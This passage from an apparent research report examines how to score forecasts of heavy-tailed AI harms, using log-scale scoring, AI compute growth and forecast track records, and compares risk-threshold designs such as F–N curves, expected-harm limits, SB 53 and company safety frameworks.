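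Checking the occurrence ratio takes much less data. Suppose forecasts for a year imply five AI losses of at least $10 million. If the forecasts are right and the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more is only about 3%. Reviewers could therefore detect within a few years that forecasts of the number of large losses were off by a factor of two, if forecasters give probabilities for fixed dollar levels in advance.

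Severity is easier to check where comparable observations are plentiful. Developers who test a model on 100,000 queries could use tail calibration to check whether their forecasts of its riskiest responses match the results on new queries. Insurers that pool their claims could do the same for moderately large losses. Neither check would cover the rare disasters that might cause most of the harm, so forecasts of those would still depend on the assumption that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the observed data.

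## Whether a logarithmic scale helps: AI computing power

Forecasters often try to avoid the problems of extreme outcomes by asking about powers of ten, or by scoring the logarithm of the outcome. AI computing power is a good test of this approach because it has grown by several powers of ten in a few years and, unlike harm from AI, has a detailed record and some forecasts with known results.

### A Pareto loss on a logarithmic scale

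If X follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, its natural logarithm exceeds t whenever X exceeds e^t, so

P(log X > t) = e^(−αt)

This is an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Its mean and standard deviation both equal 1/α, so they are finite for every α above zero. A forecaster who reports the mean has an expected squared error of 1/α², and one who reports the correct distribution has an expected CRPS of 1/(2α). At α = 0.35, the exponent for stolen records, these expected scores are 8.2 and 1.4, while on the original scale both are infinite.

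Taking logarithms also keeps one loss from dominating the average. With α = 1.1, if 100 losses have an average logarithm of 0.91 and the next loss is 1,000, the average logarithm rises only to 0.97.

But the average logarithm says little about the average loss:

| α | Mean of the logarithm | That mean converted back | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 6 |
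| 1.1 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | Infinite |

If the true α is 1.1 and a forecaster says 1.2, the forecast mean loss is 45% too low, but the expected CRPS on the log scale rises by only 0.4%.

The choice of scale can also change which forecaster scores better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example in which one of two wind-speed forecasts has the better CRPS, but the other can have the better CRPS once both forecasts and the outcome are cubed. The logarithmic score does not have this problem, because changing the scale multiplies every forecaster's probability density at the outcome by the same factor, so the differences between their scores do not change.

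### Evidence from Covid-19 forecasts

Epidemiologists face a similar choice because case numbers can grow exponentially. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the CRPS. The score then measures relative error, and it also measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate. If a forecast starts from the right level and predicts an average growth rate r̂ over a time t, when the true rate is r, the error in the logarithm is

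t · |r̂ − r|

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and quadruples in a year. One forecaster expected it to double and another expected it to grow eightfold. They were equally wrong about the growth rate, and their errors on the log scale are equal. On the original scale the errors are 2 and 4, so the forecaster who expected too little growth looks better.

Bosse and colleagues tested log-scale scoring on seven models' forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations in 2021 and 2022. On the original scale, places with many cases dominated the average score. Based on the relationship they fitted to two-week forecasts, the penalty for a forecast of 100,000 cases would be about 3,000 times the penalty for a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the two penalties would differ by a factor of about two.

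Switching scales changed the ranking of the models, although the combined forecast of all the teams stayed first. The log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for predicting further growth after a peak. A health agency that wants early warning might prefer that ranking, but a hospital planning its beds has good reason to care more about errors at the peak. Bosse and colleagues therefore recommend using scores on the log scale alongside ordinary ones.

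Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of taking the logarithm of the forecasts and observations before calculating it, makes the score improper. In their simulation, overconfident models then scored best.

Zeros are also a problem because zero has no logarithm. The usual fix is to add a small amount a to every forecast and outcome, but the choice of a can determine the ranking. Suppose a forecaster predicts $1 million in AI losses for each of two years, and actual losses are zero in the first year and $1 billion in the second. If a is $1, the log errors are 13.8 and 6.9, so the first year counts twice as much as the second. If a is $1 million, the errors are 0.7 and 6.2, so the second year counts more. For rare harms, a needs to be chosen as carefully as the score, because most years may have no large loss.

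### Steady growth in computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Data-centre capacity has grown somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The stock had tripled in a year.

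No single data centre or training run accounts for much of this total. The largest data centre at the end of 2025, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of those running. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. That is roughly 0.3% of what the world's AI chips could have done in 2025. Ownership is far more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five companies held 71% of the total.

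Computing power and disaster deaths both span many powers of ten, but computing power does so because it grows at a steady rate. If the largest run grows fivefold every year, the latest year's run accounts for 80% of the sum of all the yearly records, but anyone extending the trend would have expected that. On a log scale this growth is a straight line, and a forecaster can estimate its slope from a few years of data.

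### Records set by single projects

The record for the largest data centre is less regular. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that it had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, but a handful of projects account for all the increases:

| Date | Record holder | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, expanded | 200,000 |
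| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, expanded | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The growth rate is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten past records. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Over two years, capacity would grow about 5-fold at the lowest rate and 26-fold at the highest.

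The expansion of Colossus 2 in July 2026 was due to raise the record by about a third but add less than 3% to the world's stock. Epoch AI expected no meaningfully larger site after that until the second half of 2027. The fitted line reaches about 4 million by the end of September 2027, when the projected record is still 1.1 million. Three months later the projected record is 3.7 million, much closer to the line. A logarithmic scale makes these steps look smaller but does not make their timing more regular.

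For records like this, construction schedules are more useful than a fitted curve. If Cedar Rapids opened three months late, the record at the end of 2027 would be 2.0 million instead of 3.5 million. The same delay would lower the world total by about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a small percentage of any plausible total for that date.

The record also depends on definitions. In November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest site by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but New Carlisle had more electrical power, 1,037 megawatts to 946, in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Those power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so the order is uncertain. The buildings of one data centre are usually less than 10 km apart, but Epoch AI sets no fixed limit, so counting two neighbouring campuses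 as one could create a new record without any new chips.

World totals can also jump when many buyers act at once or a large supplier expands quickly. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew more slowly, by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the average chip was about 20% more powerful. The increase of about 1 million H100-equivalents was nearly as large as the computing power of Colossus 2.

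### Forecasts with known results

In a tournament that Metaculus began in 2022, nearly 20 professional forecasters and a larger public group predicted how much computation the largest AI training run by 2025 would use. An earlier Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, covered a time when the largest runs were hundreds of times smaller. The table converts all the answers to numbers of arithmetic operations and uses Grok 4's training run as the result for 2025.

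| Forecast | Median | Result | Ratio error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier question | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 times too high | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2025, professionals | 2.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 17 times too low | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 2025, public | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 7.6 times too low | 4.3 × 10^26 |

The ratios are more informative than the absolute errors here. The professionals' forecast was less than half the public's, but their absolute error is only about 9% larger. Averaging absolute errors over all three rows would also give the earlier question almost no weight.

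The professionals' forecast was 17 times too low after three years. If they had the starting level right, they underestimated annual growth by a factor of about 2.6. But they overestimated the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2025, another record set by single projects, by a factor of 2.3, and the public overestimated it by a factor of 2.5.

Forecasts of training cost show that measuring error as a ratio can rank forecasters differently from measuring it in dollars. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's 2020 forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 with the superforecasters' 2022 forecast of $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at $490 million, so Cotra was too high by a factor of two, or $510 million. For 2024, a reasonable stand-in is $178 million, the result of Metaculus' *What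 will the most expensive AI training run be*, which makes the superforecasters too low by a factor of five, but by only $143 million. Cotra's error was smaller as a ratio but larger in dollars, and this would be true for any 2024 cost between about $71 million and $545 million. The ratio is the fairer test of who understood the trend, though by 2022 Cotra had come to think a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely.

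Forecasters on that Metaculus question gave a median of $128 million. The result was 1.4 times as large and fell within the middle half of their distribution.

Simple extrapolation is hard to beat on questions like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did no better on the 38 resolved questions than a rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or events that did not happen, which favours that kind of rule.

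### Orders of magnitude, dates and totals

A log scale suits questions about growth rates and orders of magnitude. It also suits questions about when a steadily growing quantity will reach a given level, because an error by some factor in the quantity then corresponds to a delay in the date. If the quantity grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of two moves the date by about five months, and the professionals' error of a factor of 17 moves it by about 21 months.

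A date or a range of dates is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. In Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), forecasters gave a 70% chance that someone would use about 6 × 10^23 operations to train an AI before the end of 2019. Nobody did, but that result does not show whether they were wrong by a month or a decade. Someone also has to be able to tell when a threshold has been crossed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative relies on developers' statements or, failing those, on Epoch AI's estimates to resolve its question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 operations before June 2027. If a developer kept a large training run secret, the question could resolve wrongly.

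Questions about how close models are to the record also work well while growth is steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that in each year from 2025 to 2028, 14–16 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. This count stays stable because steady growth raises the computing power used for the record and for other models together. One run ten times larger than all the others would reduce the count to almost nothing.

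Log scores are much less suitable when the absolute amount matters, as it does for electricity. Forecasters on an open Metaculus question expect 64.8 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2028, with a range of 33.5 to 108 million. The ends of that range differ by only half an order of magnitude. But OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent in 2025. Even if chips in 2028 need half as much, the high end would require about 40 gigawatts more than the low end, or 50 times the average demand of San Diego.

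Converting a log forecast back into an expected total also requires an adjustment. If the forecast is a bell curve on the log scale and its 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times it, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Someone who budgets for the median will on average spend far more than planned. With a Pareto tail, the adjustment depends on α and can be infinite.

A log score can favour the forecaster whose estimate of total harm is less accurate. Suppose there are nine losses of $10,000 and one of $1 billion. One forecaster predicts the nine small losses exactly but expects $100 million for the large one. Another predicts half the true amount for each small loss and gets the large one right. On a base-10 scale their average errors are 0.10 and 0.27, so the first forecaster scores better, even though it underestimates the total by 90% and the second underestimates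 it by only $45,000.

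## Setting risk thresholds when rare events carry most of the harm

Governments and developers need estimates of harm to decide which AI systems people may build or release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately reduced. A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm beyond which a developer may not build or release a system without further measures. Most AI thresholds are based on something else, such as what a model can do.

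Suppose two AI systems each have a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of causing an accident that kills at least ten people. Above ten deaths, the death toll follows a Pareto tail with α = 3 for system A and α = 1.1 for system B. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people is then 1 in 100 billion for A and about 1 in 16 million for B.

### Capability and compute

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply, because a developer knows how many operations it plans to use before training starts. The EU AI Act and a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, both used them to pick out models for closer oversight. But the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats compute as an initial filter at best. Better algorithms can produce dangerous systems with less computing power, and some large models have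 only harmless abilities.

Capability thresholds are more specific. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testers can assess a model's abilities more reliably than its risk. Testing for a capability doesn't require guessing how many attackers will try or how many people would die. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that capability measures avoid the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates but still take impact into account. This helps when harm is heavy-tailed, because a test can show whether a model removes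 an obstacle to one of the largest disasters even though no record is long enough to give their probability.

However, a system's abilities are only a proxy for its risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect circumstances such as who might attack. If ten times as many people used a system, its accidents could become ten times as frequent without any change in its measured abilities.

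### The chance of exceeding a set harm

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the chance of a bad outcome directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, Koessler and colleagues give the example of limiting how much a system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

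Proponents of risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given level of harm, consider them more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm that people want to prevent. A regulator can also use a probability to compare an AI system with a chemical plant, and the probability is still defined when the average harm is infinite. Reviewers need far fewer events to check forecasts of how often losses exceed a fixed level than to estimate a tail exponent.

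But systems A and B have the same chance of killing at least ten people, so a limit on that chance would either allow both or stop both. It would also give B's developer no reason to make the worst accidents smaller. A limit on the chance of killing at least 1,000 people would separate the two systems, but it wouldn't cover smaller accidents.

The limit also has to match the scope of the developer's analysis. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler's paper, advise stricter limits when an analysis covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. For example, if the analysed scenarios account for a quarter of the total risk, an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 a year becomes 1 in 40,000 a year for those scenarios.

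### Expected harm

A limit on expected harm accounts for both how often accidents happen and how many people they kill. The formula for a Pareto tail gives 0.00015 expected deaths a year from accidents with at least ten deaths for system A, and 0.0011 for system B. A limit of 0.0005 expected deaths a year from such accidents would allow A but not B.

Another advantage of expected deaths is that they can be added across risks, even related ones. If a system causes 0.0003 expected deaths a year through cyberattacks and 0.0004 through accidents, the total is 0.0007, which exceeds a limit of 0.0005 even though each risk alone would meet it. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers tend to judge each risk separately and rarely explain how they decide whether the total is acceptable. Decision-makers can also weigh the total against expected benefits, although Ziosi and colleagues consider cost–benefit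 analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty.

The weakness of this test is that its result depends on the exponent α. If B's α were 1.5 instead of 1.1, its expected deaths would fall to 0.0003 a year and it would pass. Telling those two values apart takes about 185 accidents of this size, too many for any regulator to wait for. If α is 1 or less, the expected number of deaths is infinite unless the analyst imposes a cap.

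An expected value also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as no worse than one certain death. A limit on expected shortfall would give more weight to disasters, but it depends on the tail in the same way.

### A limit at every severity

Safety engineers can instead limit the probability at each severity with a frequency–severity curve, or F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit is usually a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a plant's curve has to stay below it at every N.

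The slope of the line determines how much large accidents can contribute. Suppose the permitted frequency is C/N, where C is a constant. For a plant exactly at the limit, accidents that kill between a and 10a people add

∫ N · (C/N²) dN = C · log 10 ≈ 2.3C

expected deaths a year. The result doesn't depend on a, so each tenfold band adds the same amount, as in a Pareto tail with α = 1. If the permitted frequency is C/N², the same band adds

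∫ N · (2C/N³) dN = 1.8C/a

so each band adds a tenth as much as the band below it.

Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch criterion for hazardous plants that limits the frequency of accidents with at least N deaths to 10^−3/N² a year. The table compares it with a 1/N line that has the same limit at ten deaths.

| Deaths | Dutch limit at the bottom of the band | Expected deaths a year from the band | 1/N limit at the bottom of the band | Expected deaths a year from the band |
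|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00023 |
| 100–1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000018 | 1 in a million | 0.00023 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.0000018 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00023 |

At the Dutch limit, accidents with at least ten deaths cause 0.0002 expected deaths a year, and 90% of those come from accidents with fewer than 100 deaths. Under the 1/N line, disasters that kill 1 million to 10 million people could contribute as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 10 to 100.

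System A meets the Dutch criterion. System B meets it at ten deaths but exceeds the limit about eightfold at 100 deaths and 63-fold at 1,000. If system B had accidents only a hundredth as often, it would still exceed the limit for accidents with more than about 1,700 deaths. The Dutch limit has the same shape as a Pareto tail with α = 2, so any hazard with a smaller α eventually exceeds it if nothing limits the death toll. Estimates of α for deaths from pandemics, wars and terrorism are all below 2.

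A curve can therefore detect a dangerous tail that a single level would miss, even when the mean is infinite. It also makes a government's aversion to disasters explicit. For example, the Dutch criterion requires an accident that kills 100 times as many people to be 10,000 times rarer.

The limits are hard to apply to the largest accidents because nobody can check their estimated frequency. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch formula would permit one accident every 10^15 years, and the 1/N line one every 10 billion years. The Dutch limit also applies to each plant separately, so a country with 1,000 plants at the limit accepts 0.2 expected deaths a year. Regulators would have to decide whether an AI model with a billion users gets the allowance of one plant or of many.

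A few separate limits may be more practical than a smooth curve. Raman and colleagues recommend graded severity scales, with bands such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths. These scales could extend to 10 million deaths. A government could set a maximum probability for each band.

### What a clean record proves

A developer might argue that a system meets a limit because it has never caused a serious accident. If accidents happen independently at a steady yearly rate r, the chance of none in n system-years is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

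e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

| System-years without an accident | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ten models that each run for three years without an accident provide 30 system-years, which shows only that the accident rate is probably below 1 in 10 per system-year. Running a million copies of one model for a year doesn't provide a million independent system-years, because the copies share the same faults. Data from an old model may also be of little use for estimating its replacement's accident rate.

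A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is a third of the 1-in-10,000 limit, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 system-years without an accident. After one accident, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 system-years in total to show that the rate is within the limit.

Aircraft makers could not show that they meet the one-in-a-billion standard with flight records alone. They would need three billion flight-hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about 820 years at ten hours a day. So engineers also have to work from the probabilities of smaller failures, as they do for nuclear reactors. AI developers can measure some of the steps towards a disaster, such as how often a model answers a dangerous request, but not how many people will try to use the answer.

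Records of smaller accidents accumulate faster, but using them to bound the frequency of larger ones requires an assumption about the tail. Suppose a long record shows that accidents with at least ten deaths happen less than once in 10,000 years. The bound for accidents with at least 1,000 deaths is then once in 100 million years if the tail exponent α is 2, but only once in 1.6 million years if α is 1.1.

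A threshold also has to specify which estimate is compared with the limit. Raman and colleagues note that developers could use either the mean estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval. For rare disasters, this choice can matter more than the limit itself. After 300 system-years without an accident, the observed rate is zero, which meets any limit, while the upper bound is 1 in 100 per system-year.

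### What laws and companies have written

California's SB 53 sets the harm threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

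SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks without specifying a probability, so the phrase could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The law's harm level determines which risks developers must address, so the missing probability matters less than it would if the law set a maximum acceptable risk. Each company chooses that maximum in its own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The possible fine gives companies a reason to write thresholds that are hard to violate.

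The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set criteria for accepting risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers can express their estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply without stating a probability. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack such a margin.

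Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found that none defined its acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity. Some of the frameworks have changed since then, but the current versions still mainly describe abilities and kinds of harm.

| Text | Harm level | Probability | Harm far above the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Same category |
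| EU code of practice | Chosen by the developer | In words or numbers | Depends on the developer's scale |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition of severe harm | Same category |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning | None in the capability thresholds | Same category |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored | None in that version | Two grades of ability, but no separate harm level |

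OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its harm level deliberately high so that the most severe risks get enough attention. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the level is 40 times California's level for deaths. With α = 1.1, accidents that kill at least 2,000 people are about 58 times rarer than accidents that kill at least 50. A company that applied the same probability limit at 2,000 deaths instead of 50 would therefore accept accidents that kill at least 50 people about 58 times as often. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document on the Californian and European rules, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. The new document also refers to "foreseeable and material" risks.

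The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy leaves California's harm level to separate compliance documents. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it specifies consequences comparable to or worse than those of Covid-19, but does not distinguish between a pandemic of that size and one that kills a billion people. The policy is more precise about abilities. For example, its threshold for automated research includes AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

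Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and on 17 April 2026 the company added a lower tier of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger an assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant, before it becomes critical. But both tiers are defined by what a model can do, so they do not set lower probability limits for larger disasters, as an F–N curve would.

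### One model or the whole industry

Total risk can grow even if each model meets a strict limit. If 20 developers each add a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the combined chance is about 1 in 500 per year.

Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the change in risk from a baseline, such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, 20 releases could multiply the risk by 6.7. Raman and colleagues object particularly to comparing each openly released model with the previous one, because developers cannot withdraw such models after release.

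Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a reasonable objection to a limit that only one company observes, but it also supports a common limit that regulators enforce.

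### False precision and hidden judgements

Critics of numerical thresholds object that numbers can make risks seem better understood than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. An OECD article on discussions around the AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cautions against the analogy with aviation and nuclear power. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may span a very broad range and so provide no clear threshold. For example, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from engineered pathogens was 1% among experts, which would exceed a limit of 0.1%, but 0.01% among superforecasters, which would meet it.

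Defenders of explicit risk limits reply that capability thresholds contain the same judgement, less visibly. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance a year of causing an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, and a developer releases any model that raises their chance of success by less than half. That rule accepts an extra risk of up to 0.05 percentage points a year, and at that limit at least 50 additional expected deaths a year. If the rule instead allowed any model that didn't raise the chance "significantly", it would still imply a number, but one that outsiders would find harder to challenge. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards.

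This reply is convincing about the choice of limit, since every rule for releasing a model accepts some risk, but it does not improve the estimates. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) pointed out that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. This is easy when the tail is heavy, because a small change in α can move expected harm across the limit.

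Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the epidemic example, a limit of 0.02 percentage points would let a model raise attackers' chance of success by at most 20%. If the number of attempts doubled, the permitted increase would fall to 10%. The calculation is rough, but it shows when a capability threshold needs to change, which the word "significantly" does not. Limits in powers of ten, at several severities, would also imply less precision than a single figure for expected deaths.

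In aviation, regulators rather than manufacturers set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For AI, Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.
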